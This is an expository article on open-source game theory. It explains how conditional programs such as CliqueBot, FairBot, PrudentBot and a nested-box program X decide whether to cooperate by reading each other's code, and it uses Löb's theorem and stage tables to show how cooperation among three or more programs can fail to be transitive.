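# Non-transitive cooperation among three or more conditional programs

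## Programs that read each other's code before they act

A conditional program reads the source code of the other players in a game and uses it to decide whether to cooperate or defect. Its cooperation test is the condition the others must meet for it to cooperate. Economists, logicians and computer scientists have studied such programs since the 1980s, mostly in pairs. With three or more programs, cooperation can fail in a new way, where program A cooperates with program B and B cooperates with program C, but A and C defect against each other.

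Lists of approved programs show how easily this happens. Suppose that each program carries a list of source codes, and cooperates with an opponent if and only if the opponent's code is on the list:

- A lists A and B.
- B lists A, B and C.
- C lists B and C.

Programs A and B list each other, so they cooperate, and so do B and C. But A and C don't list each other, so both defect when they meet. Three programs in this position form a *non-transitive triple*. All three work as written, and B's author cannot make A and C cooperate even though B lists them both.

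### The Prisoner's Dilemma with an exchange of code

Most of the work on conditional programs uses the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles with this structure at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the name and the story about prisoners. *Program Equilibrium*, by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, defines the payoffs as years saved from a five-year sentence. If both suspects stay silent (cooperate), each serves two years and scores 3. If both inform on each other (defect), each serves four years and scores 1. If only one informs, the informer serves no time and scores 5, and the other serves five years and scores 0.

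| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Defecting gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. The one-shot game has no later round in which to reward or punish, so both players defect and get 1, though both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both cooperated.

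Each player now submits a program instead of an action. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs C (cooperate) or D (defect), which is its move in the Prisoner's Dilemma. X(Y) = C means that X cooperates when it plays Y. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, define the outcome of X against Y as the pair (X(Y), Y(X)).

When programs can read each other's code, the argument for defection changes. D still beats C against any fixed action of the opponent, but the opponent's action may now depend on the text that the first player submits. If a player replaces a cooperative program with one that defects, the other program may switch to D as well.

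A program that receives its opponent's code can simulate the opponent and respond to what it does. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. The two most relevant ways to avoid this regress are to compare the programs' texts without running them and to search for a proof of what the opponent will do.

### CliqueBot and program equilibrium

The earliest approach was to compare the programs' text. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, described a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against everything else. R. Preston McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 paper, which Howard discovered only as his own article was going to print. Howard imagined a tournament in which five copies of this program and five programs that always defect each play every other program once. With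 his payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, each copy scores 2 against each of the other four copies and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 13. Each defector scores 1 in each of its nine games, for a total of 9.

Howard showed that a program can recognise itself if it is written in two parts, with the second part a quotation of the first. It can't simply quote its own full text, because the quotation would have to contain itself. Instead, the program checks that its opponent's text begins with the quoted passage and continues with the same passage in quotation marks. Howard printed a 37-line version in BASIC. He also observed that the method easily gives two different programs that recognise each other. Approved lists need something of this kind if A's list is to contain the full text of B while B's list contains the full text of A.

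Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, gave the self-recognising program its usual name, CliqueBot. They also identified the property that makes it safe, calling a program X *unexploitable* if there is no program Y such that X(Y) = C and Y(X) = D. CliqueBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only with its copies, which also cooperate with it. When two unexploitable programs meet, they either both cooperate or both defect.

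The economic side of the idea is due to Tennenholtz (2004), in the original *Program Equilibrium*. His starting point was John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is at once a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Take one program for each of n players, p₁, …, pₙ, and let Uᵢ be the payoff of player i when all of them run. The programs form a *program equilibrium* if no player can gain by handing in something else while the others keep theirs:

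Uᵢ(p₁, …, pᵢ′, …, pₙ) ≤ Uᵢ(p₁, …, pᵢ, …, pₙ) for every player i and every alternative program pᵢ′.

This is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, applied to the choice of programs instead of actions. Two CliqueBots form such an equilibrium because each player gets 3, while a player who submits any other text faces a defecting CliqueBot and gets at most 1.

Tennenholtz also proved that in any game with finitely many players and strategies, program equilibria can deliver every feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player at least as much as the others could hold that player down to. Each program again compares everybody's text with its own, and if one player has deviated, the rest punish that player. However, two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, as Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion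 in Open-Source Game Theory*.

Program equilibrium is a property of one particular combination of programs, which leaves an important gap for mixed groups. Two teams may each submit a program that is in perfect cooperative equilibrium with its own copies, but the theorem does not cover what happens when the two teams' programs interact.

CliqueBots cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, so trivial differences in code prevent cooperation. Howard noted that inserting a few extra spaces in a line of his program, and adjusting its quotation of itself to match, creates a new type that recognises itself but not the original. The population then splits into nearly identical types that defect against one another. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, adds the case of a program that does exactly the same thing but is written in a different programming language.

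Barasz and colleagues considered letting the program hold a list of approved source codes instead of just one, including only programs that cooperate back. They found this brittle because it takes a group of cooperators as given and leaves the author to work out who belongs in it. There is also a problem when a listed program is edited. If A's author corrects even a typing error in a comment, A's source code no longer matches the copy on B's list. And two careful authors can choose different groups, as the example at the start shows. Nakayama instead extended Howard's program to recognise suitably similar programs as its kin.

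### FairBot and Löb's theorem

A better program would respond to what the opponent does, however the opponent's code is written. FairBot, which goes back to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev, cooperates with an opponent if and only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard system of axioms for the whole numbers. PA's axioms are only about numbers, but programs can be encoded as numbers, so "X cooperates with FairBot" can be written as a statement of arithmetic, which PA may or may not prove.

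Proofs are strings of symbols too, so one can encode them in the same way. For any sentence φ there is therefore an arithmetical sentence to the effect that some number encodes a PA proof of φ. Logicians abbreviate it as □φ, "φ is provable". Levine takes care to separate this from PA ⊢ φ, which is a claim that we make from outside, namely that PA does prove φ. The box belongs inside the system: □φ is a sentence that can itself occur in a PA proof. A FairBot's proof about its opponent can thus include steps about the opponent's own search for proofs. In this notation the definition of FairBot is

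FairBot(X) = C if and only if □[X(FairBot) = C].

FairBot is unexploitable because it cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. If PA proves only true statements about these programs, then X does cooperate.

What two FairBots do is much less obvious. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, and the other is waiting for a proof about the first. Mutual cooperation would be consistent with the definitions, and on the face of it so would mutual defection. One might well expect the two searches to chase each other for ever and find nothing. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the question:

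**Löb's theorem.** If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, if PA can prove □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ is true"), then PA can prove φ itself. Anyone who trusts PA believes that whatever it proves is true, and so accepts □φ → φ for every φ. But PA can prove this implication only for the sentences that it can prove anyway. When φ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, the result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: if PA could prove that it never proves a contradiction, it would prove one.

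Suppose two people write FairBots in different ways, FairBot₁ and FairBot₂. Let p be the sentence "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and q the sentence "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". Barasz and colleagues' proof is as follows.

1. PA ⊢ (□q → p) and PA ⊢ (□p → q). This is how the two programs work: each cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. PA ⊢ (□p ∧ □q) → (p ∧ q). This combines the two halves of line 1.
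3. PA ⊢ □(p ∧ q) → (□p ∧ □q). A proof of "p and q" yields a proof of p and a proof of q.
4. PA ⊢ □(p ∧ q) → (p ∧ q). Chain line 3 with line 2.
5. PA ⊢ p ∧ q. Apply Löb's theorem to line 4, with "p and q" as φ.

So PA proves that both cooperate. Each program searches for a proof that the other cooperates, finds one, and cooperates. The argument uses the source code only at line 1, where PA must be able to establish from each text what that program does when a proof exists. After that, layout, variable names and programming language make no difference. Barasz and colleagues show that the two programs can use different formal systems, so long as both systems include a common core strong enough for the argument.

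Cooperation and defection both looked consistent, and Barasz and colleagues attribute the cooperative outcome to the positive form of the test. FairBot looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates, and defects if it finds none. Löb's theorem makes a statement provable when its provability would make it true, and here only the statement about cooperation has that property.

FairBot as defined searches through infinitely many proofs, and no algorithm can decide in general whether PA proves a given sentence. Oesterheld (2022) therefore remarks, in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, that FairBot isn't a computer program in the usual sense. A bounded version examines only proofs up to some length k and defects if it finds no proof of cooperation. Critch and colleagues call this version DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and Duclaux and colleagues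 call it DupocBot. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate once k is large enough, which follows from a bounded form of Löb's theorem that Andrew Critch developed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016).

How large that is remains an open problem, according to Levine, who would like an explicit threshold for even one concrete proof system. The limit matters because a search of 10 characters is too short to prove even that a program which always defects will defect, as Critch and colleagues observe, while a billion characters should be enough in any reasonable proof language. Duclaux and colleagues have checked the cooperation result by machine in the proof assistant Lean.

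FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone and that any player could exploit for 5 points. FairBot's designers disliked this, so they created PrudentBot, which adds a second test to avoid it.

### Pair games and the group game

There is only one way to play the Prisoner's Dilemma with two players, but there are at least two ways to play it with three, and the same programs can do well in one and badly in another.

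In *pair games*, every two programs play their own Prisoner's Dilemma, and a program may treat each partner differently. Three programs play three games. If everyone cooperates with everyone, each program earns 3 + 3 = 6. The list programs from the beginning earn less:

| Program | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 3 | – | 4 |

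The three programs earn 14 in total instead of 18, and the whole loss falls on A and C. B earns 6, the same as it would if all three cooperated with one another, so B's author could study B's results for a long time without seeing any sign of a problem.

In the *group game*, each program takes a single action that affects everyone. One example is what economists call a public goods game. Each of three players has 1 unit and either keeps it or contributes it to a common pot. The contributions double, and all three players share the pot equally, whether or not they contributed. Contributing counts as cooperating.

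| Number who contribute | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | – |
| 2 | 4/3 | 7/3 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 5/3 |
| 0 | – | 1 |

Each contributed unit becomes 2 units in the pot, which are split equally among the three players. A contributor therefore loses 1/3 of a unit, whatever the others do, and each of the other two gains 2/3. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by keeping the unit, but all three end with 2 units if everyone contributes and only 1 if nobody does.

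The definition of a conditional program extends easily to groups. Van der Hoek and colleagues define a program for an n-player game as a function that takes all n texts, its own included, and returns one action. Because it returns only one action, A can't contribute for B and withhold from C in the group game, though it can cooperate with B and defect against C in pair games. An approved list doesn't determine what A should do when only some of the other players are on it. Suppose that all three list programs contribute only if everybody present is on the list. A withholds because C is not on its list, C withholds because A is not on its list, and B, whose list includes both, contributes alone. B ends with 2/3, less than the 1 it could have kept, while A and C get 5/3 each. B was unexploitable in pair games, but A and C exploit it here even though its list hasn't changed. Choosing a sound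 condition for a group is therefore a separate problem, and Barasz and colleagues listed games with more than two players among their open questions.

### The cooperation graph

For pair games there is a convenient picture. Draw each program as a point, and join two points with a line if the two programs cooperate with each other. The list programs give

A ——— B ——— C

with no line between A and C. If the set contains several copies of one program, each copy gets its own point, because a program need not cooperate with itself. Howard's two programs that recognise each other, for instance, each defect against their own copies.

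The lines have no direction because mutual cooperation is *symmetric*: if X and Y cooperate with each other, so do Y and X. A relation is *transitive* if, whenever it holds between X and Y and between Y and Z, it also holds between X and Z. "Has the same text as" is transitive, so a population of CliqueBots never contains a non-transitive triple. The population divides into separate blocks, with a line between every two programs in the same block and no lines between blocks. Mutual cooperation is not always transitive. The line between A and B depends on A's test of B's code and B's test of A's code. Neither this line nor the one between B and C requires A to check C.

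If all the programs are unexploitable, a missing line always means mutual defection, so the graph determines every payoff. In a set of n programs, a program with d lines earns 3 from each of its d partners and 1 from each of the other n − 1 − d programs, for a total of n − 1 + 2d. A earns 2 + 2 = 4, and B earns 2 + 4 = 6. Each missing line lowers the payoff of each program at its ends by 2 points.

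If two programs in the graph have no line between them but are connected through others, the first three programs on the shortest chain between them form a non-transitive triple, because a line from the first to the third would make the chain shorter. So a set of programs avoids such triples only if it splits into complete blocks, as the CliqueBots do. For example, Oesterheld showed that, with suitable settings, any two of four quite differently built programs cooperate. The four include the proof-based FairBot and a program that simulates its opponent but cooperates outright with a small probability. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them, so the five programs form a complete block of four and one isolated point, with no non-transitive triple.

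Transitivity fails when programs are more generous than CliqueBot but not all in the same way. Howard described such a population in 1988, for a different purpose. A "superior" program runs on a fast computer and always has time to work out what a slower "inferior" program will do, and then does the same. People who write inferior programs know this, so they store the superior program's text and have their programs cooperate with it. Inferior programs also cooperate with copies of themselves, and defect against all other types. The graph is a star, with the superior program at the centre and every inferior type joined only to it. Any two inferior types make a non-transitive triple with the centre. With one superior program and ten inferior ones, all of different types, the payoffs used here give the centre 30 points and each of the others 12. Full cooperation would have given everyone 30.

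Cooperation can still fail to be transitive when FairBot is the middle program. Suppose A's list contains A and FairBot, and C's list contains C and FairBot. PA can easily prove that A cooperates with FairBot, because the proof only requires comparing two texts, so FairBot cooperates with A. The same goes for C. A and C still defect against each other, because neither is on the other's list and neither uses what FairBot has proved.

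In pair games, group-wide cooperation means that the graph is complete, with all n(n − 1)/2 lines present. A complete graph does not guarantee cooperation in the group game. Three programs may cooperate in every pair and still keep their units when all three meet, because each must then choose a single action toward both partners, and a test written for one opponent does not determine that choice.

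## Working out which pairs cooperate

To find out which approved-list programs cooperate, we only need to check which programs each one lists. Proof-based programs are harder, because FairBot's move depends on what is provable in PA about the opponent, and the opponent's move may depend on what is provable in PA about FairBot. Löb's theorem settled the match between two FairBots, but a mixed set contains many pairs, and Duclaux and colleagues describe such arguments as "laborious and error-prone by hand". For a large class of programs, we can use a small table of ones and zeros instead.

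### The stage table

The first step is to write each program's cooperation test as a formula. Let Z be any opponent, and let Z(FairBot) stand for the sentence "Z cooperates with FairBot". Then FairBot's formula is

FairBot(Z) ↔ □Z(FairBot),

where ↔ means "if and only if". CooperateBot's formula is ⊤, a sentence that is always true. DefectBot, the program that always defects, has the formula ⊥, which stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1 and is never true.

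The method works if the formulas mention the opponent's moves only inside boxes. Barasz and colleagues call such programs *modal agents*, and they allow the formula to mention the opponent's moves against other, simpler programs too. The table for a pair is filled in as follows:

1. Make a row for each program's move and for each box in the formulas. The columns are stages, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Write 1 for true and 0 for false.
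2. Give □φ a 1 at a stage if φ has a 1 at all earlier stages. Stage 0 has no earlier stages, so every box starts at 1.
3. Work out each program's move from the boxes in the same column, then go on to the next column.
4. Stop when the boxes have stopped changing. A program whose row has settled at 1 cooperates, and one whose row has settled at 0 defects.

FairBot against DefectBot is a simple worked example. FairBot's formula becomes □⊥.

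| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot cooperates with FairBot: ⊥ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FairBot cooperates with DefectBot: □⊥ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

FairBot's row starts at 1 because there is no earlier stage at which DefectBot could have defected. From stage 1 onwards, DefectBot has defected at an earlier stage, so FairBot's row falls to 0 and both programs defect.

For two FairBots, each row is the box of the other:

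| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both start at 1, and no 0 ever appears that could bring either of them down. They cooperate, as Löb's theorem says they should.

The calculation can stop once two neighbouring columns agree in every box, because all later columns will be the same. A box can change from 1 to 0 but never back, because the stage at which its contents failed comes before every later column. A pair whose formulas contain b different boxes, counting boxes within boxes, therefore settles by stage b at the latest.

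### Why the settled value is the answer

The rule for boxes comes from *Kripke semantics*, which evaluates sentences at possible worlds, some of which can "see" others. □φ is true at a world if φ is true at every world it sees. The forum post *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* compares this to using truth tables in ordinary logic. For provability logic, the logic of □ when it means "PA proves", we can take the worlds to be the stages, arranged in a line so that each sees all the earlier ones.

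Stage 0 describes a situation in which □⊥ is true, so PA proves a contradiction and therefore everything else. At stage 1, □⊥ is false but □□⊥ is true, so PA is consistent but proves that it isn't. At stage 2, □□⊥ is also false, but □□□⊥ is true. If PA proves only true statements, all of these sentences are false in reality. Reality therefore comes after every numbered stage, and a row that has settled on a value has that value in reality too.

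The table also shows how strong a proof system must be to prove the outcome. PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom ¬□⊥, "PA is consistent" (¬ means "not"). PA+2 adds ¬□□⊥, which says that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. PA proves the sentences in these tables that are true at every stage. Since ¬□⊥ is false only at stage 0, PA+1 proves those that are true from stage 1 onwards, and similarly PA+n proves those that are true from stage n onwards. FairBot's row has a 1 at stage 0, so PA can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA+1 can. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (2014), note that for every pair of programs they define, some PA+n proves what the two do.

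Each column follows from the earlier ones, so a table can be completed in only one way. Barasz and colleagues prove that the formulas of modal agents likewise determine their moves against each other uniquely. They contrast this with the approach of van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, who looked for combinations of moves consistent with every program's condition. In many interesting cases there are several such combinations or none.

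We can also use the table to check calculations done by other means. Arbital's online tutorial *Modal combat* works through a match between FairBot and a program that cooperates if and only if it *cannot* prove that its opponent cooperates. I'll refer to this program by its formula, ¬□Z.

| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot cooperates with the contrary program | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
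| The contrary program cooperates with FairBot | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

FairBot defects and the contrary program cooperates, so FairBot exploits it. Arbital correctly concludes that FairBot defects, but its derivation contains an error. Its formula for the contrary program's move simplifies to ¬□□⊥, which it calls false, although the formula is true from stage 2 onwards. Software is safer for larger sets, and LaVictoire and colleagues published a Haskell program that computes these outcomes.

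All of this assumes unlimited proof search, as FairBot's original definition does. LaVictoire and colleagues call this a conceptual simplification and say their theorems also hold for bounded programs "with the right parameters". A 1 in a table is therefore a prediction about programs with large enough proof-search limits.

### PrudentBot and its two tests

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies but defects against CooperateBot. PrudentBot does this with two tests. PA must prove that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and PA+1 must prove that the opponent defects against DefectBot:

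PrudentBot(Z) ↔ □Z(PrudentBot) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬Z(DefectBot)).

The part before ∧ ("and") is FairBot's test. The part after it, the *DefectBot test*, is true if PA proves "if PA is consistent, then Z defects against DefectBot", which amounts to proving in PA+1 that Z defects against DefectBot. In a stage table, the DefectBot test is 1 if Z(DefectBot) was 0 at every earlier stage, ignoring stage 0.

CooperateBot fails the DefectBot test because it cooperates with DefectBot at every stage:

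| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CooperateBot passes the DefectBot test | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CooperateBot cooperates with PrudentBot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

PrudentBot's row settles at 0 from stage 2, so PA+2 proves that it defects, which agrees with what Barasz and colleagues found.

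FairBot passes. Its only 1 against DefectBot is at stage 0, which the test leaves out:

| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot cooperates with DefectBot | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FairBot passes the DefectBot test | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Once FairBot has passed PrudentBot's DefectBot test, each program only has to look for a proof that the other cooperates with it, so they cooperate just as two FairBots do. PrudentBot's row against DefectBot is also 1, 0, 0, 0, so PrudentBot passes its own DefectBot test and cooperates with its copies.

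The DefectBot test needs PA+1 because any proof that FairBot defects has to assume that PA is consistent. FairBot defects when it finds no proof that its opponent cooperates, so proving that it defects requires proving that no such proof exists, and an inconsistent PA would prove everything. If the test used PA, stage 0 would count, and FairBot and PrudentBot both have a 1 there against DefectBot. The test would then fail from stage 1 onwards, and this weaker PrudentBot would defect against FairBot and against copies of itself.

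Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent can defect against CooperateBot while provably cooperating with FairBot only if it checks how its opponent treats a third program. Suppose that a program's formula depends only on the opponent's move towards the program itself, and that PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot finds this proof and cooperates back. The formula therefore can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, so the program must cooperate with CooperateBot too.

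### A link that fails by exploitation

CooperateBot, FairBot and PrudentBot form a non-transitive triple. FairBot cooperates with both of the others, but PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. Any program that cooperates with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot can take PrudentBot's place, because FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot.

The payoffs differ greatly from those of the three list programs, which earned 4, 6 and 4:

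| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | – | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| FairBot | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 3 | – | 8 |

With the list programs, the missing link meant mutual defection, so the programmers who wrote A and C both had a reason to repair it. Here the missing link means that PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot. PrudentBot earns 5 from CooperateBot, and its programmer would lose 2 points by restoring cooperation. Only CooperateBot's programmer has a reason to act, and could raise their total from 3 to 6 by replacing CooperateBot with FairBot.

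PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, while FairBot cooperates with it, and one could see FairBot's generosity as a virtue. Barasz and colleagues defend the defection on the grounds that "CooperateBot" can describe almost anything whose behaviour doesn't depend on ours, such as a cold virus that could mutate into something worse but won't. Nobody feels obliged to reward the virus by spreading it. This defence is reasonable for a virus but weaker when CooperateBot stands for a person's interests, and the formula doesn't distinguish the two cases.

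### PrudentBot, FairBot and program X

A set of unexploitable programs can't fail in this way, since two unexploitable programs always make the same move when they meet. The set can still contain a non-transitive triple, even if every program in it cooperates with copies of itself.

The example comes from *Is there only one FairBot?*, a 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong. It began with the observation that several differently written FairBots had turned out to be equivalent. James Payor's version cooperates if PA proves "if my cooperation is provable, then my opponent cooperates". The stage table shows why it is equivalent to FairBot. At the first stage where the opponent's row has a 0, Payor's program has not yet dropped to 0, so "my cooperation is provable" is still 1 and the implication fails. Payor's program then drops to 0 at the next stage, as FairBot would.

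The opening post asked whether FairBot might be the only unexploitable program that cooperates with itself and looks only at its opponent's move towards it. A commenter, who had worked on the question with the AI model Claude, answered that this is true of formulas with no box inside another box. With two nested boxes there is a counterexample, program X:

X(Z) ↔ □□Z(X).

FairBot needs a proof that its opponent cooperates, while X needs a proof that such a proof exists. X is unexploitable because PA proves only true statements. If PA proves that a proof of Z's cooperation exists, one does exist, and Z cooperates.

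A forum comment is not a reviewed result, but the stage table is enough to check this one. Two copies of X have a 1 at every stage, because both start at 1 and nothing brings them down. The same is true of X and FairBot:

| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X cooperates with FairBot: □□FairBot(X) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot cooperates with X: □X(FairBot) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

So FairBot cooperates with X, and it also cooperates with PrudentBot. The table for PrudentBot and X is longer, because X's extra box delays its response:

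| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA is inconsistent: □⊥ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X cooperates with DefectBot: □□⊥ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X passes the DefectBot test | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PA proves that X cooperates: □X(PrudentBot) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **PrudentBot cooperates with X** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PA proves that PrudentBot cooperates: □PrudentBot(X) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
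| **X cooperates with PrudentBot** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

By stage 5 every box is at 0, so nothing can change after that. PrudentBot's values are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and X's are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0. Both stay at 0, so the two programs defect against each other.

X and PrudentBot fail to cooperate because of X's row against DefectBot. FairBot's row against DefectBot is 1, 0, 0, 0, and the DefectBot test ignores the 1 at stage 0. X's row has a second 1, at stage 1, which the test counts. X therefore fails the test from stage 2 onwards, and PrudentBot's row becomes 0 even though its other test is still satisfied at stage 2. X's row becomes 0 two stages later, one stage for each of X's boxes, and only because PrudentBot's row did. Without the DefectBot test, PrudentBot would be FairBot, and both rows would stay at 1.

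X cooperates with DefectBot only if □□⊥ holds, that is, if PA proves its own inconsistency. PA doesn't prove this, so X defects against DefectBot. But PrudentBot needs a proof in PA+1 that X defects against DefectBot, so PA+1 would have to prove ¬□□⊥. This means that PA doesn't refute its own consistency, or equivalently, that adding the axiom "PA is consistent" to PA doesn't produce a contradiction. PA with that axiom is PA+1, so PA+1 would have to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent system of this kind.

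X and FairBot both defect against DefectBot, but PrudentBot treats them differently because proving that X defects requires a stronger system. X would pass a DefectBot test in PA+2. A reply in *Is there only one FairBot?* makes the related point that X is unexploitable, but not *provably* unexploitable in the system that PrudentBot uses.

The comment also lists a more natural program than X with the same problem, a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 instead of PA. Against DefectBot its formula is □(¬□⊥ → ⊥), which is equivalent to □□⊥, so it fails the DefectBot test as X does. Against PrudentBot its row is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and PrudentBot's is 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, so both defect. Giving FairBot a stronger proof system, a seemingly harmless improvement, therefore loses PrudentBot's cooperation while keeping that of the ordinary FairBot.

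Limits on proof search could change this result, and whether this pair cooperates may then depend on the two programs' limits as well as on the formulas. If X searches only up to some length, its search against DefectBot ends after finitely many steps, and PA can prove that the search fails by checking every step. Duclaux and colleagues point out that this proof may be longer than X's search limit. A PrudentBot with a much higher limit could still find the proof, and X would then pass the DefectBot test.

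### The pairwise matrix

CliqueBot has to be handled separately. Modal agents always treat two modal agents with the same formula alike, even if their programs are worded differently. CliqueBot defects against a reworded copy of itself, so Barasz and colleagues conclude that it isn't a modal agent. Its row is still easy to fill in, with 1 at every stage if the opponent has exactly its text and 0 at every stage otherwise. FairBot, PrudentBot and X all defect against it, for the same reason that they defect against DefectBot.

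In each cell below, the first letter is the move of the program on the left and the second is the move of the program at the top. The labels (a) and (b) mark the pair that does not cooperate in each non-transitive triple.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | C, C | C, D | C, D | C, C | C, D (a) | C, C |
| **DefectBot** | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |
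| **CliqueBot** | D, C | D, D | C, C | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| **FairBot** | C, C | D, D | D, D | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| **PrudentBot** | D, C (a) | D, D | D, D | C, C | C, C | D, D (b) |
| **X** | C, C | D, D | D, D | C, C | D, D (b) | C, C |

The two non-transitive triples are:

- (a) CooperateBot – FairBot – PrudentBot, where PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot.
- (b) PrudentBot – FairBot – X, where PrudentBot and X defect against each other.

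We can find them by taking each program in turn as the middle one and checking whether its partners cooperate with each other. FairBot has three partners: CooperateBot, PrudentBot and X. CooperateBot and X cooperate, so CooperateBot, FairBot and X form a complete group. The other two pairs of partners don't cooperate, which gives (a) and (b). No other program is the middle of such a triple. CooperateBot's two partners, FairBot and X, cooperate with each other, and so do X's two partners, CooperateBot and FairBot. PrudentBot has only one partner, and DefectBot and CliqueBot have none.

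PrudentBot's DefectBot test causes both missing links. It raises PrudentBot's score against CooperateBot to 5, compared with FairBot's 3, but lowers its score against X to 1, compared with FairBot's 3. If each of the six programs plays each of the others once, these differences cancel, and PrudentBot and FairBot both finish with 11 points. PrudentBot scores higher than FairBot if the set contains more copies of CooperateBot than of X, and lower if it contains fewer.

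## How cooperation tests fail to match

PrudentBot's DefectBot test caused both missing links in the last table, but two programs can fail to cooperate for other reasons. Restoring a link requires knowing why it is missing, because a change that works in one case may not work in another. Four kinds of mismatch come up in work on conditional programs: a tolerance for small differences, opposite burdens of proof, limits on time or proof length, and recognition in one direction only. One family of tests never produces non-transitive triples.

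### Tests that sort programs into kinds

Mutual cooperation is transitive if every program belongs to exactly one kind and two programs cooperate if and only if they are of the same kind. If A and B are of the same kind, and so are B and C, then A and C must be as well. CliqueBots work like this, with a program's text as its kind, but even a trivial change to the text creates a new kind.

If a program can belong to more than one kind, cooperation is no longer guaranteed to be transitive. Suppose that two programs cooperate exactly when they have an author in common. Ann wrote A, Ann and Bob wrote B together, and Bob wrote C. Then A cooperates with B and B cooperates with C, but A and C don't cooperate because they have no author in common.

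Cooperation can also fail to be transitive when programs use different tests to decide which programs to cooperate with. Suppose A cooperates only with programs from its own company, C cooperates only with programs in its own programming language, and B accepts a match on either. If B shares only a company with A and only a language with C, B cooperates with both, and both cooperate with B, but A and C defect against each other.

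So we need to check whether we can label each program by looking at that program alone, so that every test amounts to comparing labels. FairBot's test doesn't work this way, because it depends on what the opponent does against FairBot, which is a fact about two programs. A set of programs with tests like FairBot's may contain no non-transitive triple, but the tests don't guarantee this.

### Similarity with a tolerance

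We can make CliqueBot less strict by letting it cooperate with programs that are nearly the same as itself. Suppose the difference between two programs is their distance along a line, with A at 0, B at 0.4 and C at 0.8. Each program cooperates with any program that is at most 0.5 away.

| Pair | Difference | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.4 | both cooperate |
| B and C | 0.4 | both cooperate |
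| A and C | 0.8 | both defect |

Small differences add up, so if A is within the tolerance of B and B is within the tolerance of C, A and C can differ by up to twice the tolerance. Ten programs spaced 0.4 apart would each cooperate only with their immediate neighbours, so 9 of the 45 possible pairs would cooperate. Successive versions of one program could form such a chain, with each version cooperating with the next but the oldest and newest defecting against each other.

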